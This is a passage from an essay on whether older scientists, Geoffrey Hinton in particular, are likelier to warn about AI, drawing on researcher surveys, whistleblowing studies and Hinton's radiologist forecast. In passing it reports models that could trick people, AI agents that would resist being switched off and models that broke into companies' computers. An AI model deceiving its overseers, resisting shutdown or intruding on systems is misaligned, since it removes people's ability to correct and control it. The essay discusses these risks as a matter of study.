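| Ilya Sutskever | Extinction statement, May 2023 | 36 | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Yes |

Ten of the sixteen were under 60. The nine who clearly built the technology had a median age of 48 and the other seven had a median age of 66, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Hinton's example. Most of the older ones either hadn't built the technology, like Einstein and Wald, or had a debatable part in it, like Chargaff.

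Hinton is the only person in the table whose first prominent warning meets every part of the definition. Franck was old enough, but his report was secret. Bohr was eight weeks short of the age threshold. Bohr, Bethe and Rotblat issued late-career warnings at 64, 89 and 87, but each had already been voicing concerns for years. Nobody in the recombinant DNA dispute qualifies unless Chargaff counts as a builder.

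The best-known group statements also differ in their signatories' ages. The eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had a median age of 56, and only five had reached 60, although people remember it as an old men's appeal. The eleven scientists who signed Berg's letter had a median age of about 43, and none was older than 48. Young physicists were also prominent after the war. William Higinbotham, the first chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, was 35 when he went to Washington to lobby for civilian control of atomic energy.

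The age of the technology probably explains much of the difference. Gene splicing was about two years old when Berg's group wrote, so its inventors were still running busy laboratories. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. Deep learning developed much more slowly. Hinton was 38 when he helped popularize backpropagation in 1986 and 74 when ChatGPT appeared. When a technology takes that long to work, its builders can grow old before there is much to warn about. Builders who joined later, like Sutskever, were still young when they warned.

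These medians are all weak evidence because the names are hand-picked. Famous people are easier to find, and older scientists have had longer to become famous. Replacing Einstein, Wald and Rickover with three young signers of Szilard's petition would cut the median age of the whole table from 57 to about 47. The medians also depend on which of a scientist's warnings is counted. Bethe helped to write a chapter about the nuclear danger in 1946, when he was 39, so even 43 may be too high for him.

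More seriously, the table leaves out everyone who stayed silent. It gives some reason to doubt that most warnings come from older scientists, but it can't show whether an older builder is more likely to warn than a younger one. That would require a count of all the builders at each age, which nobody seems to have made. Surveys of AI researchers come closer, since they include people who will never be in the news.

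### Two surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried in October 2023 to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They found about 20,000 email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. They received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those they reached.

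The team asked all of them to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. The team also asked each person one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The median chance given for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent, whether or not the question was limited to the next 100 years.

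The remaining version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median rose to 10 per cent. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers a lot.

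The answers also varied widely between people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for the general extinction question as 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, which happens when a minority gives very high figures. In the same study, audience members at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question beforehand, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, but people who attend such an event are not typical researchers.

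Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is not unusual in the field. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 10 per cent or more. LeCun's view that the risk is low is also common, since about 42 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive since 2020. In June 2024 they invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, to take a survey. They offered no payment. The final sample of 4,260 people included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it in other fields.

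In one survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and 3.4 per cent of them named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In a separate question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Even the most common worry got less than 11 per cent of answers, so 3.4 per cent is not as small as it looks. The researchers sorted the answers into about fifty categories, some of which cover similar fears. Another 4.0 per cent of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and remain under their direction, and 1.0 per cent concerned disempowerment. The three categories add up to at most 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges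 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. She still thinks, rightly, that it corrects the impression that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

### Why both figures can be accurate

A researcher might give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. If every researcher thought like this, Grace's team would find a median of 5 per cent and O'Donovan's team would find that nobody put extinction first.

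Grace and colleagues' own results support this. They also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the problems were ranked by extreme concern. The two teams therefore got fairly similar answers when they asked about worry.

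The figures are still somewhat in tension, because anyone who took a 5 per cent chance of human extinction entirely seriously might be expected to worry about it more than about fake videos. Some of the 5 per cent answers are probably quick guesses from people who had to give a number. Only about a tenth of Grace's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

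### The dispute over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and gives researchers no other way to describe the risks. They also point out that the group that ran the survey, AI Impacts in Berkeley, focuses on existential risk.

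Others had raised similar complaints earlier. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

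The complaint about prediction is fair, and Grace's team largely accepts it, writing that experts' forecasts should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. But O'Donovan's team is wrong to suggest that the survey offered only one way of describing the risks, since its list of eleven problems included inequality, bias and authoritarian control. Grace's team also published the range of answers, and newspapers that quoted only the median did more than the team to hide it.

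Grace replied to her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, before O'Donovan's team published its March 2026 paper. She argued that the rival survey was weaker in most of the ways that matter, because its response rate was 4 per cent, the team reported no attempt to measure whether non-respondents had different views, and about a fifth of the completed surveys were missing from the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Grace's figure is correct for the people they analysed, who were about 4 per cent of those invited.

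Her complaint that they hadn't clearly said how they chose whom to invite is weaker now, because the 2026 paper explains how. They also say they kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked to consent, which presumably accounts for the missing fifth.

Grace also has good evidence against the suspicion that her survey disproportionately attracted worried people. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and so are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm, still gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. Her sample is probably more representative of people publishing at the leading AI conferences, while O'Donovan's open question is better for finding out what researchers are thinking about. Both surveys are at least two years old, and opinions may well have changed since.

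### Seniority and concern

Margaret Mitchell, one of Hinton's critics in 2023, ignored her invitation to Grace's survey. She told Scientific American that busy senior people were less likely to reply, so the results might lean towards junior researchers. Mitchell was partly right. Grace's team found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person they contacted.

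This would distort the results only if senior researchers had different opinions, which the team also checked. Among all participants, 57.8 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The figure was 59.0 per cent for those with 1,000 or more citations, 56.3 per cent for those with 10,000 or more, and 54.7 per cent for those who had started their doctorates by 2003. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect.

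Time in the field is a partial exception. The share was 54.4 per cent among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4 per cent with at least ten, and 48.0 per cent with at least twenty. If anything, veterans were slightly less worried. The drop is hard to judge because the team doesn't say how many people were in each group. With 100 veterans, the margin of error on their figure would be about 10 percentage points, enough to cover the whole gap. With 300, it would be under 6, and the gap would probably be real. The team has put its anonymized data online, and AI Impacts released code for a reanalysis in December 2024, so this may be fairly easy to settle.

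Other differences between researchers seem to matter more than seniority. On the extinction question, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's argument about sub-goals. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them. Field's sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

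In an older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues questioned 327 researchers in natural language processing a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Thirty-six per cent of respondents, and 46 per cent of the women, thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents' worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, but not by age or seniority.

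Citations, years since starting a doctorate and time in the field are each at most weakly linked to concern, but nobody has measured the effect of being over 60 or of having built the technology. Someone who started a doctorate in 2003 was probably in their forties when Grace's team wrote to them, and the team invited only people who had published the year before, which excludes most retired researchers. No one has separated the few researchers who invented the main methods from the thousands who use them.

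The respondents also knew the results would be anonymous, so their answers are evidence of what they believed in private, not of what they would have been willing to say under their own names. If veterans are no more worried than their junior colleagues, belief alone can't explain why the best-known warnings about AI have come from older men. The explanation more likely involves who can speak out at little risk and whom reporters choose to call.

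## Freedom to speak late in a career

The argument that older scientists are freer to speak goes like this:

1. Warning the public about your own field is costly.
2. The cost falls as you gain seniority and savings, and it falls furthest when you retire.
3. So late-career scientists say in public what many of their colleagues only think.

There is plenty of evidence that scientists can suffer for issuing warnings. It is much less clear that they risk less when they are older, or that retired scientists who issue warnings are speaking for silent colleagues.

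### What a warning can cost

A scientist who speaks up can lose a job, a grant, a security clearance, company shares or friends. Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly over advice the government had asked him for. In AI, the main losses so far have been jobs and shares.

Timnit Gebru didn't intend to make a public protest when she and several colleagues wrote a research paper in 2020 about the risks of large language models. That November, a Google vice-president told her to withdraw the paper or remove the authors' names. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, and that the vice-president responded only by asking her to confirm that she had complied. On 2 December Google cut off her account, and she learned from her staff that she no longer had a job. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her.

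Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting Gebru. She said she worried that Google would retaliate against her team. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the team, and accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in his early thirties, refused, although he thought this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But employees deciding whether to sign couldn't have known that they would keep their shares if they refused.

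The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. They also asked them to allow open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

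By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say they were punished for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. In an open letter, the three warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell which side is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The firings could frighten other employees whichever side is right, because describing a safety problem often requires sensitive information.

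Some employees have talked to reporters instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety. An unnamed researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

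Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a tiny share of the two companies' staff. The phrase "many employees" is the sources' impression, not a count. Anonymity protects the sources, but it makes their warning harder to assess because readers can't check how close they are to the models. Someone like Hinton has an advantage because he can put his name to what he says.

### What employees say openly

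Researchers other than Hinton can speak out too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done training research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two people still working at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

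More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

These people did not wait until retirement to speak. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing it. An employee can say at fairly low risk that AI might kill everyone, particularly if the chief executive has said so too. Telling a reporter how an unreleased model behaved in last week's test is riskier. The Axios sources were anonymous largely because they were discussing private matters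 of this sort, which a retired scientist usually doesn't know about.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the survey by Grace and colleagues, by contrast, senior researchers were about as worried as everyone else, although a few leading companies may well differ from the whole field. Marks could also have gotten this impression if junior and senior staff were equally worried but only the senior ones felt safe saying so at work.

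### Whether seniority makes speaking cheaper

Szilard is the best historical example of seniority protecting someone, since he fared much better after his petition than its less famous signers did. Research on whistleblowing gives less support to the idea that seniority generally protects people who speak out.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to people's intention to report wrongdoing than to whether they actually reported it. The workplace best predicted who suffered retaliation.

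They explain why seniority might matter by distinguishing "voice", which means complaining, from "exit", which means leaving. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes their suggestion that older, longer-serving employees in higher positions are "more likely to have the commitment and power to employ voice". This is close to the argument from freedom, but it concerns people who stay, and it is about who speaks rather than who avoids retaliation. If the workplace best predicts retaliation, a 35-year-old with a tolerant employer may be safer than a 60-year-old with a vindictive one.

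Later studies have not settled the matter. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions, with 289,458 participants. Only two of the studies it discusses looked at age. One found that trainee auditors' willingness to report wrongdoing outside the organization fell with age, but few of them can have been near retirement. The other found no effect.

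The findings on rank also conflict. In one study, senior staff had stronger intentions to report than middle or junior staff. Four others found stronger intentions among lower-level employees, such as supervisors, than among senior managers, but three of those four came from the same two researchers. People with little experience or a short time in the organization were less likely to report, which fits the argument that people are freer to speak late in their careers.

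In more than half of the 217 studies, people said what they would do in an imaginary case, which is a poor way to measure courage. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared intended and actual whistleblowing among 1,416 employees and found that people underestimated how much retaliation would affect them. Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, report that whistleblowing becomes more common when the wrongdoing is more serious, when financial rewards are larger and when the workplace approves of it. An employer or a government could change the last two to encourage people to speak earlier in their careers.

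This research does not reliably measure how much easier people find it to speak out as they age. It also mostly concerns employees who report wrongdoing. Hinton did not do that, but fear of punishment can silence scientists who warn about a technology too.

Bargaining power probably affects scientists' freedom to speak more than age does. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading the dissent inside AI companies. Many are young, but rival companies would gladly hire them. A scientist of 60 with a mortgage and only one possible employer may have much less freedom.

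### What retired people can still lose

William Astore, a retired US Air Force lieutenant colonel, did not criticize the military publicly until 2007, two years after he left it. More than a decade into retirement, he was still hesitant. In *Why It's So Hard for Members of the Military to Speak Out* (Astore, 2016), he mentions hate mail and the loss of his peers' respect, and says an officer never really leaves the military, noting that people still occasionally call him "colonel". He also describes officers who keep quiet because they don't want a reputation for being difficult and because a defence contractor might later double or triple their pay.

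The most senior officers often have the best jobs waiting for them. Hartung (2023) found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who had retired in the previous five years went to work for the arms industry, for example as board members, consultants or lobbyists. Danny Sjursen, a retired Army major, complained in Naked Capitalism's *Why No Retired Generals Oppose America's Forever Wars* that not one four-star officer had become a public critic of nearly 19 years of American wars. Most of the dissent came from retired colonels and lieutenant colonels, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seniority and a good pension freed people to speak.

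Scientists have similar ties. A retired AI researcher may own shares in AI companies, advise a former student's start-up or hope to keep being invited to meetings with ministers. Colleagues may also decide that the person has become bitter or is no longer thinking clearly, as some biologists did with Chargaff. Retirement removes the risk of being fired but only reduces most of the other risks.

Freedom to speak late in a career also reduces the consequences of being wrong. An employee who publicly predicts a disaster that never comes may have to explain it to colleagues for years, while an 80-year-old may not live long enough to face the criticism. Freedom lets people express careless doubts as easily as carefully considered ones.

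Even so, the argument explains why retirement should lead to more warnings than reassurances, even among people who were no more worried than average. Companies seldom punish employees for saying that their products are safe, so if fear has kept employees from sharing some opinions, most of those opinions will be worries.

### Retirement syndrome

Some writers use the term "retirement syndrome" for officials who turn against a policy after they stop being responsible for it. The term usually means the stress of giving up work. In a newspaper column republished by Common Dreams (2007), James Carroll credited the newer meaning to Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied Hiroshima survivors. Carroll's best-known example was President Eisenhower, who warned about the "military-industrial complex" in his 1961 farewell address after presiding over its growth for eight years. He also named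 Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, and General George Lee Butler, who had commanded American nuclear forces and called for their abolition after he retired.

The phrase "retirement syndrome" appeared again in August 2016, in Tom Engelhardt's introduction to Astore's essay. Engelhardt, who edited the website that published the essay, wrote that it had long been his "private term" for people who become critics of their former selves. He may have invented the term independently or picked it up and forgotten where. Astore doesn't use it in the essay, which is about why people keep quiet while they are still serving.

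Carroll and Engelhardt both asked why these men had waited until they had lost the power to act. That is a fair complaint about Eisenhower, who was commander-in-chief, but less fair to most scientists, who never had that kind of power. The word "syndrome" also makes a change of position sound like an illness without explaining it.

One explanation is that these people had doubts all along. In 1986 Astore was a young lieutenant supporting the test of a missile for destroying satellites. He loathed the idea of putting weapons in space, but he said nothing and even hoped the test would go well. McNamara revealed in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. He had kept this from the public for about twenty years, while official policy allowed first use. If these recollections are accurate, both men already held these views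 while in service and expressed them publicly only after they left.

The rival explanation is that leaving an institution changes what people believe. Someone who spends every day on a project, among friends who work on it too, has little time and little reason to wonder whether it should exist. Astore writes that the demands of the mission are powerful factors in "suppressing morality and critical thinking", which goes further than saying officers hide their opinions. People who retire have more time to think and start to meet people who never took the project for granted. They also no longer need to believe that their daily work is worthwhile.

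Neither explanation fully fits Butler. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he came to see that the war his command planned and practised for, with about 10,000 weapons on each side, would have made life as people know it unsustainable. By his own account, he was already appalled by the war plan when he reviewed it as commander in 1991, and he cut the list of targets heavily. So he had changed his mind and begun to act before he retired, but he waited until afterwards to call for abolition. The Cold War was also ending, which could make a policy that had seemed necessary in 1985 look senseless in 1995, even to someone whose job hadn't changed.

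These explanations are hard to separate because people misremember their old opinions. Somebody who changed their mind at 65 may sincerely recall having doubts at 50. Dated letters and diaries would help, as would anonymous surveys of the same people before and after retirement, but nobody seems to have followed AI researchers in this way. Which explanation is right affects whether retired scientists speak for others. If they were hiding their doubts, some colleagues who still have jobs are probably hiding the same ones, but if leaving changed their minds, they may be speaking only for themselves.

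Neither explanation fits Hinton very well. He changed his mind while he was still at Google, so leaving can't have caused the change, and he spoke out within months, so he hadn't kept the belief to himself for decades. At most, his retirement explains a short delay and a franker tone. Bengio didn't leave his post before speaking. Coxon left because he was worried. Cases like his make it look as though leaving turns people into critics, when some critics were more likely to leave.

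### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker's complaint about Hinton's timing was about how he had treated other people who had spoken up. Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, helped organize Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build AI for US military drones, and later helped lead a mass walkout over sexual harassment. She left in 2019 and told Silicon Republic that year that executives had retaliated by excluding her and threatening to demote her. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to leave.

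In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* (May 2023), Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said that Gebru, Mitchell and others had taken real risks much earlier in their careers, and that he had not supported them. She had not seen him at the protests or heard him object when Google hired a union-busting firm. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if they are safe, so a famous colleague who stays silent while a company punishes them tacitly endorses the punishment.

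Whittaker was also angry about whose warnings people listened to. Women, particularly Black women, had been among the first to raise specific concerns about AI, and she thought the public ignored them until it heard the same thing "from the father". Hinton had just told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that harms to poor and marginalized people were existential for them, and that Hinton could overlook this because he had millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups.

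Hinton told CNN, "I think it's easier to voice your concerns if you leave the company ..." He also wrote that he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect Google. Whittaker answered, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," but she didn't think leaving was more effective. Employees who act together can refuse to do the work, which a person who has resigned can no longer do.

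The Project Maven protest shows that employees can change a company's decisions from inside. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition, some resigned, and Google gave up the contract. But they were asking one company to drop one project. Hinton wanted the whole industry and several governments to take a danger seriously, and a strike at Google would not have achieved that. Leaving also let him speak more plainly, because nobody could mistake his opinion for the company's.

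Hinton's timing has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. If he had given the same warning in 2018, at great personal sacrifice, the evidence for it would have been weaker, because the models that changed his mind didn't exist yet. Whittaker separately argued against the danger itself, saying that people can still unplug the servers. That argument depends on how AI systems behave, and it looks weaker now that models have broken into other companies' computers.

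Whittaker's objection is stronger as a criticism of Hinton's conduct. Nobody can fairly blame him for failing to warn about extinction in 2020, when he didn't think it was close. But he didn't need any opinion about extinction to defend Gebru's right to publish a paper. When she lost her job, he was a few days short of 73 and had a Turing Award and a professorship, so he could have supported her at very little risk. Whittaker could only describe what she had seen, and he may have helped in private without her knowing. Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment.

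In June 2024 Hinton did something closer to what she had wanted when he, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the *Right to Warn* letter, which asked for protection that Gebru had called for in 2020.

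## What a builder still knows late in a career

Somebody can be free to speak and still know too little to be worth hearing. When Hinton retired, he knew a great deal about how neural networks work, but his warning was also about where AI was heading and what it would do to society. Building a technology teaches people most about how it works, less about where it is heading, and least about how it will affect society.

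Builders learn how a technology works through constant correction. A network either learns to recognize a cat or fails to, and the researcher usually finds out within days. By 2023 Hinton had been getting corrections like this for about fifty years. But knowing how networks learn, which he helped to invent, is different from knowing what a particular network has learned. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, doubts that even Hinton saw at the time how powerful his approach would become. A language model learns what words mean by learning to predict the next word, without being given a dictionary. GPT-3 answered 40 per cent of standard questions about what other people are thinking, and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent, though nobody had set out to build that ability. LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, dark surprises.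 Wright reasonably replies that the field's recent history is full of such surprises.

Forecasting is harder. A builder has a feel for which obstacles are fundamental, but progress also depends on chips, money and other people's ideas, and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. The effects on society depend on employers, laws, voters and armies, and building the technology doesn't teach a scientist how these work.

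### The radiologists

Hinton's best-known mistake was a prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he was 68, he said people should stop training them. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as also saying, "It might be 10 years," which some retellings leave out.

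Those ten years are now up. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic has 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

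Hinton predicted the technology much more accurately. By early 2026 US regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors at reading some images.

Radiologists' jobs survived for reasons that have little to do with neural networks. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. The main American public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Cheaper and faster imaging also led doctors to order more scans, and caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

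A hospital would also have a statistical reason to keep a doctor who finds fewer nodules than an AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI that finds 95 per cent of the nodules in lung scans and a doctor who finds 90 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10). Real misses overlap, because a faint nodule is hard for both, but the two together could still miss fewer than the AI alone.

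In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That fairly describes his technical claim, but "stop training radiologists" was advice about jobs, and hospitals that followed it would now be even more short-staffed.

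### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls people who make this kind of mistake "trespassers." They have expertise in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack it. His first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist and double Nobel laureate who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. On Ballantyne's account, expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these "hybridized" questions.

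Trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their field, can argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely justify any of these defences. He allows that general principles sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when shooting at an underwater target at a new depth. But he reads the wider research as showing that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people whose skills don't transfer tend to think they do. Hinton would have benefited from consulting a hospital manager before making his 2016 prediction about radiologists.

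A prediction of AI takeover involves questions from several fields. Whether an agent with a task to finish would resist being switched off is a largely technical question that researchers can test. Whether it could get past the people and computers guarding it is a question for security specialists. Whether companies would keep building such agents after seeing the danger depends on economics and politics. What would happen to people after a takeover is a further question. Hinton has used his figure of 10 to 20 per cent for two different events. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, it is the chance that AI eventually takes control, while in other interviews it is the chance that AI wipes people out. A builder has no special knowledge of how likely a takeover is to lead to extinction.

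On Ballantyne's account, experts can stay within their competence by making conditional claims. Hinton, for example, can say with authority that if companies build agents much cleverer than people and give them open-ended tasks, the agents will probably try to avoid being switched off. That claim is a large part of his warning and, unlike his percentage, doesn't depend on a theory of how governments behave.

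Ballantyne's rule, applied strictly, would silence nearly everybody, because no field has observed a takeover and nobody is an expert on the whole question. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognized, as long as the trespasser knows whom to defer to and how. Hinton deferred in this way in 2026 when he took Paul Christiano's shorter timeline seriously.

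Scientists who reassure the public can also go beyond their expertise. LeCun claims that the urge to dominate comes from social evolution, which is a question for biology and psychology. He also expects engineers to fix AI's problems gradually, which depends on whether companies give them the time. Neither view follows from knowing how to build a network that reads handwriting.

### Long memories and old ideas

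One advantage older builders have over their successors is that they remember forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Hinton and LeCun remember promises like that, but they also remember when most of their colleagues dismissed neural networks. These memories support opposite conclusions. Someone who dwells on Simon's forecast will distrust talk of superhuman machines, while someone who dwells on the dismissal of neural networks will distrust people who say such machines can't be built.

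Breadth is another advantage. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, so he is better placed than most engineers to compare networks with brains. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that scientists who keep moving between fields produce innovative work throughout their careers, while specialists decline with age.

But Hinton has had no inside view of a leading company since May 2023, so a junior employee may know more than he does about the newest models. Older researchers also rely more on older ideas. Nintil, a research blog, summarizes *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, a study of biomedical papers, as showing that about 22 per cent of researchers at the start of their careers cited new ideas, compared with 15 per cent of those forty years in. The study also found that papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to use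 newer ideas. Hinton's 2012 paper with his two graduate students had that arrangement.

In a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui and colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists and found that the average age of the work they cite rises by about a month for every year of their careers. Older scientists were better at combining existing ideas and less likely to produce papers that displaced earlier ones. James Evans, one of the team, said older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them" (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). That goes well beyond the data, since a fall from 22 to 15 per cent isn't immunity. The team also measured displacement by whether later papers cite a paper without citing its sources, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026)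 objects that this can only show that younger researchers cite differently.

### Do older scientists resist new theories?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978, using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. By Nintil's account, 50 of the 67 scientists accepted the evolution of species within ten years of the book's publication in 1859. (Hektoen International gives the sample as 78.) Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for the holdouts, which partly supports Planck. But age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in who accepted the theory, and among those who did, it made no difference to how soon they accepted it.

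A review of 28 scientific controversies, covering almost 4,000 scientists, found that those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea in a dispute. The correlation between age and support ranged from −0.50 for Freud's theories, which younger scientists favored much more, to about zero in some other disputes.

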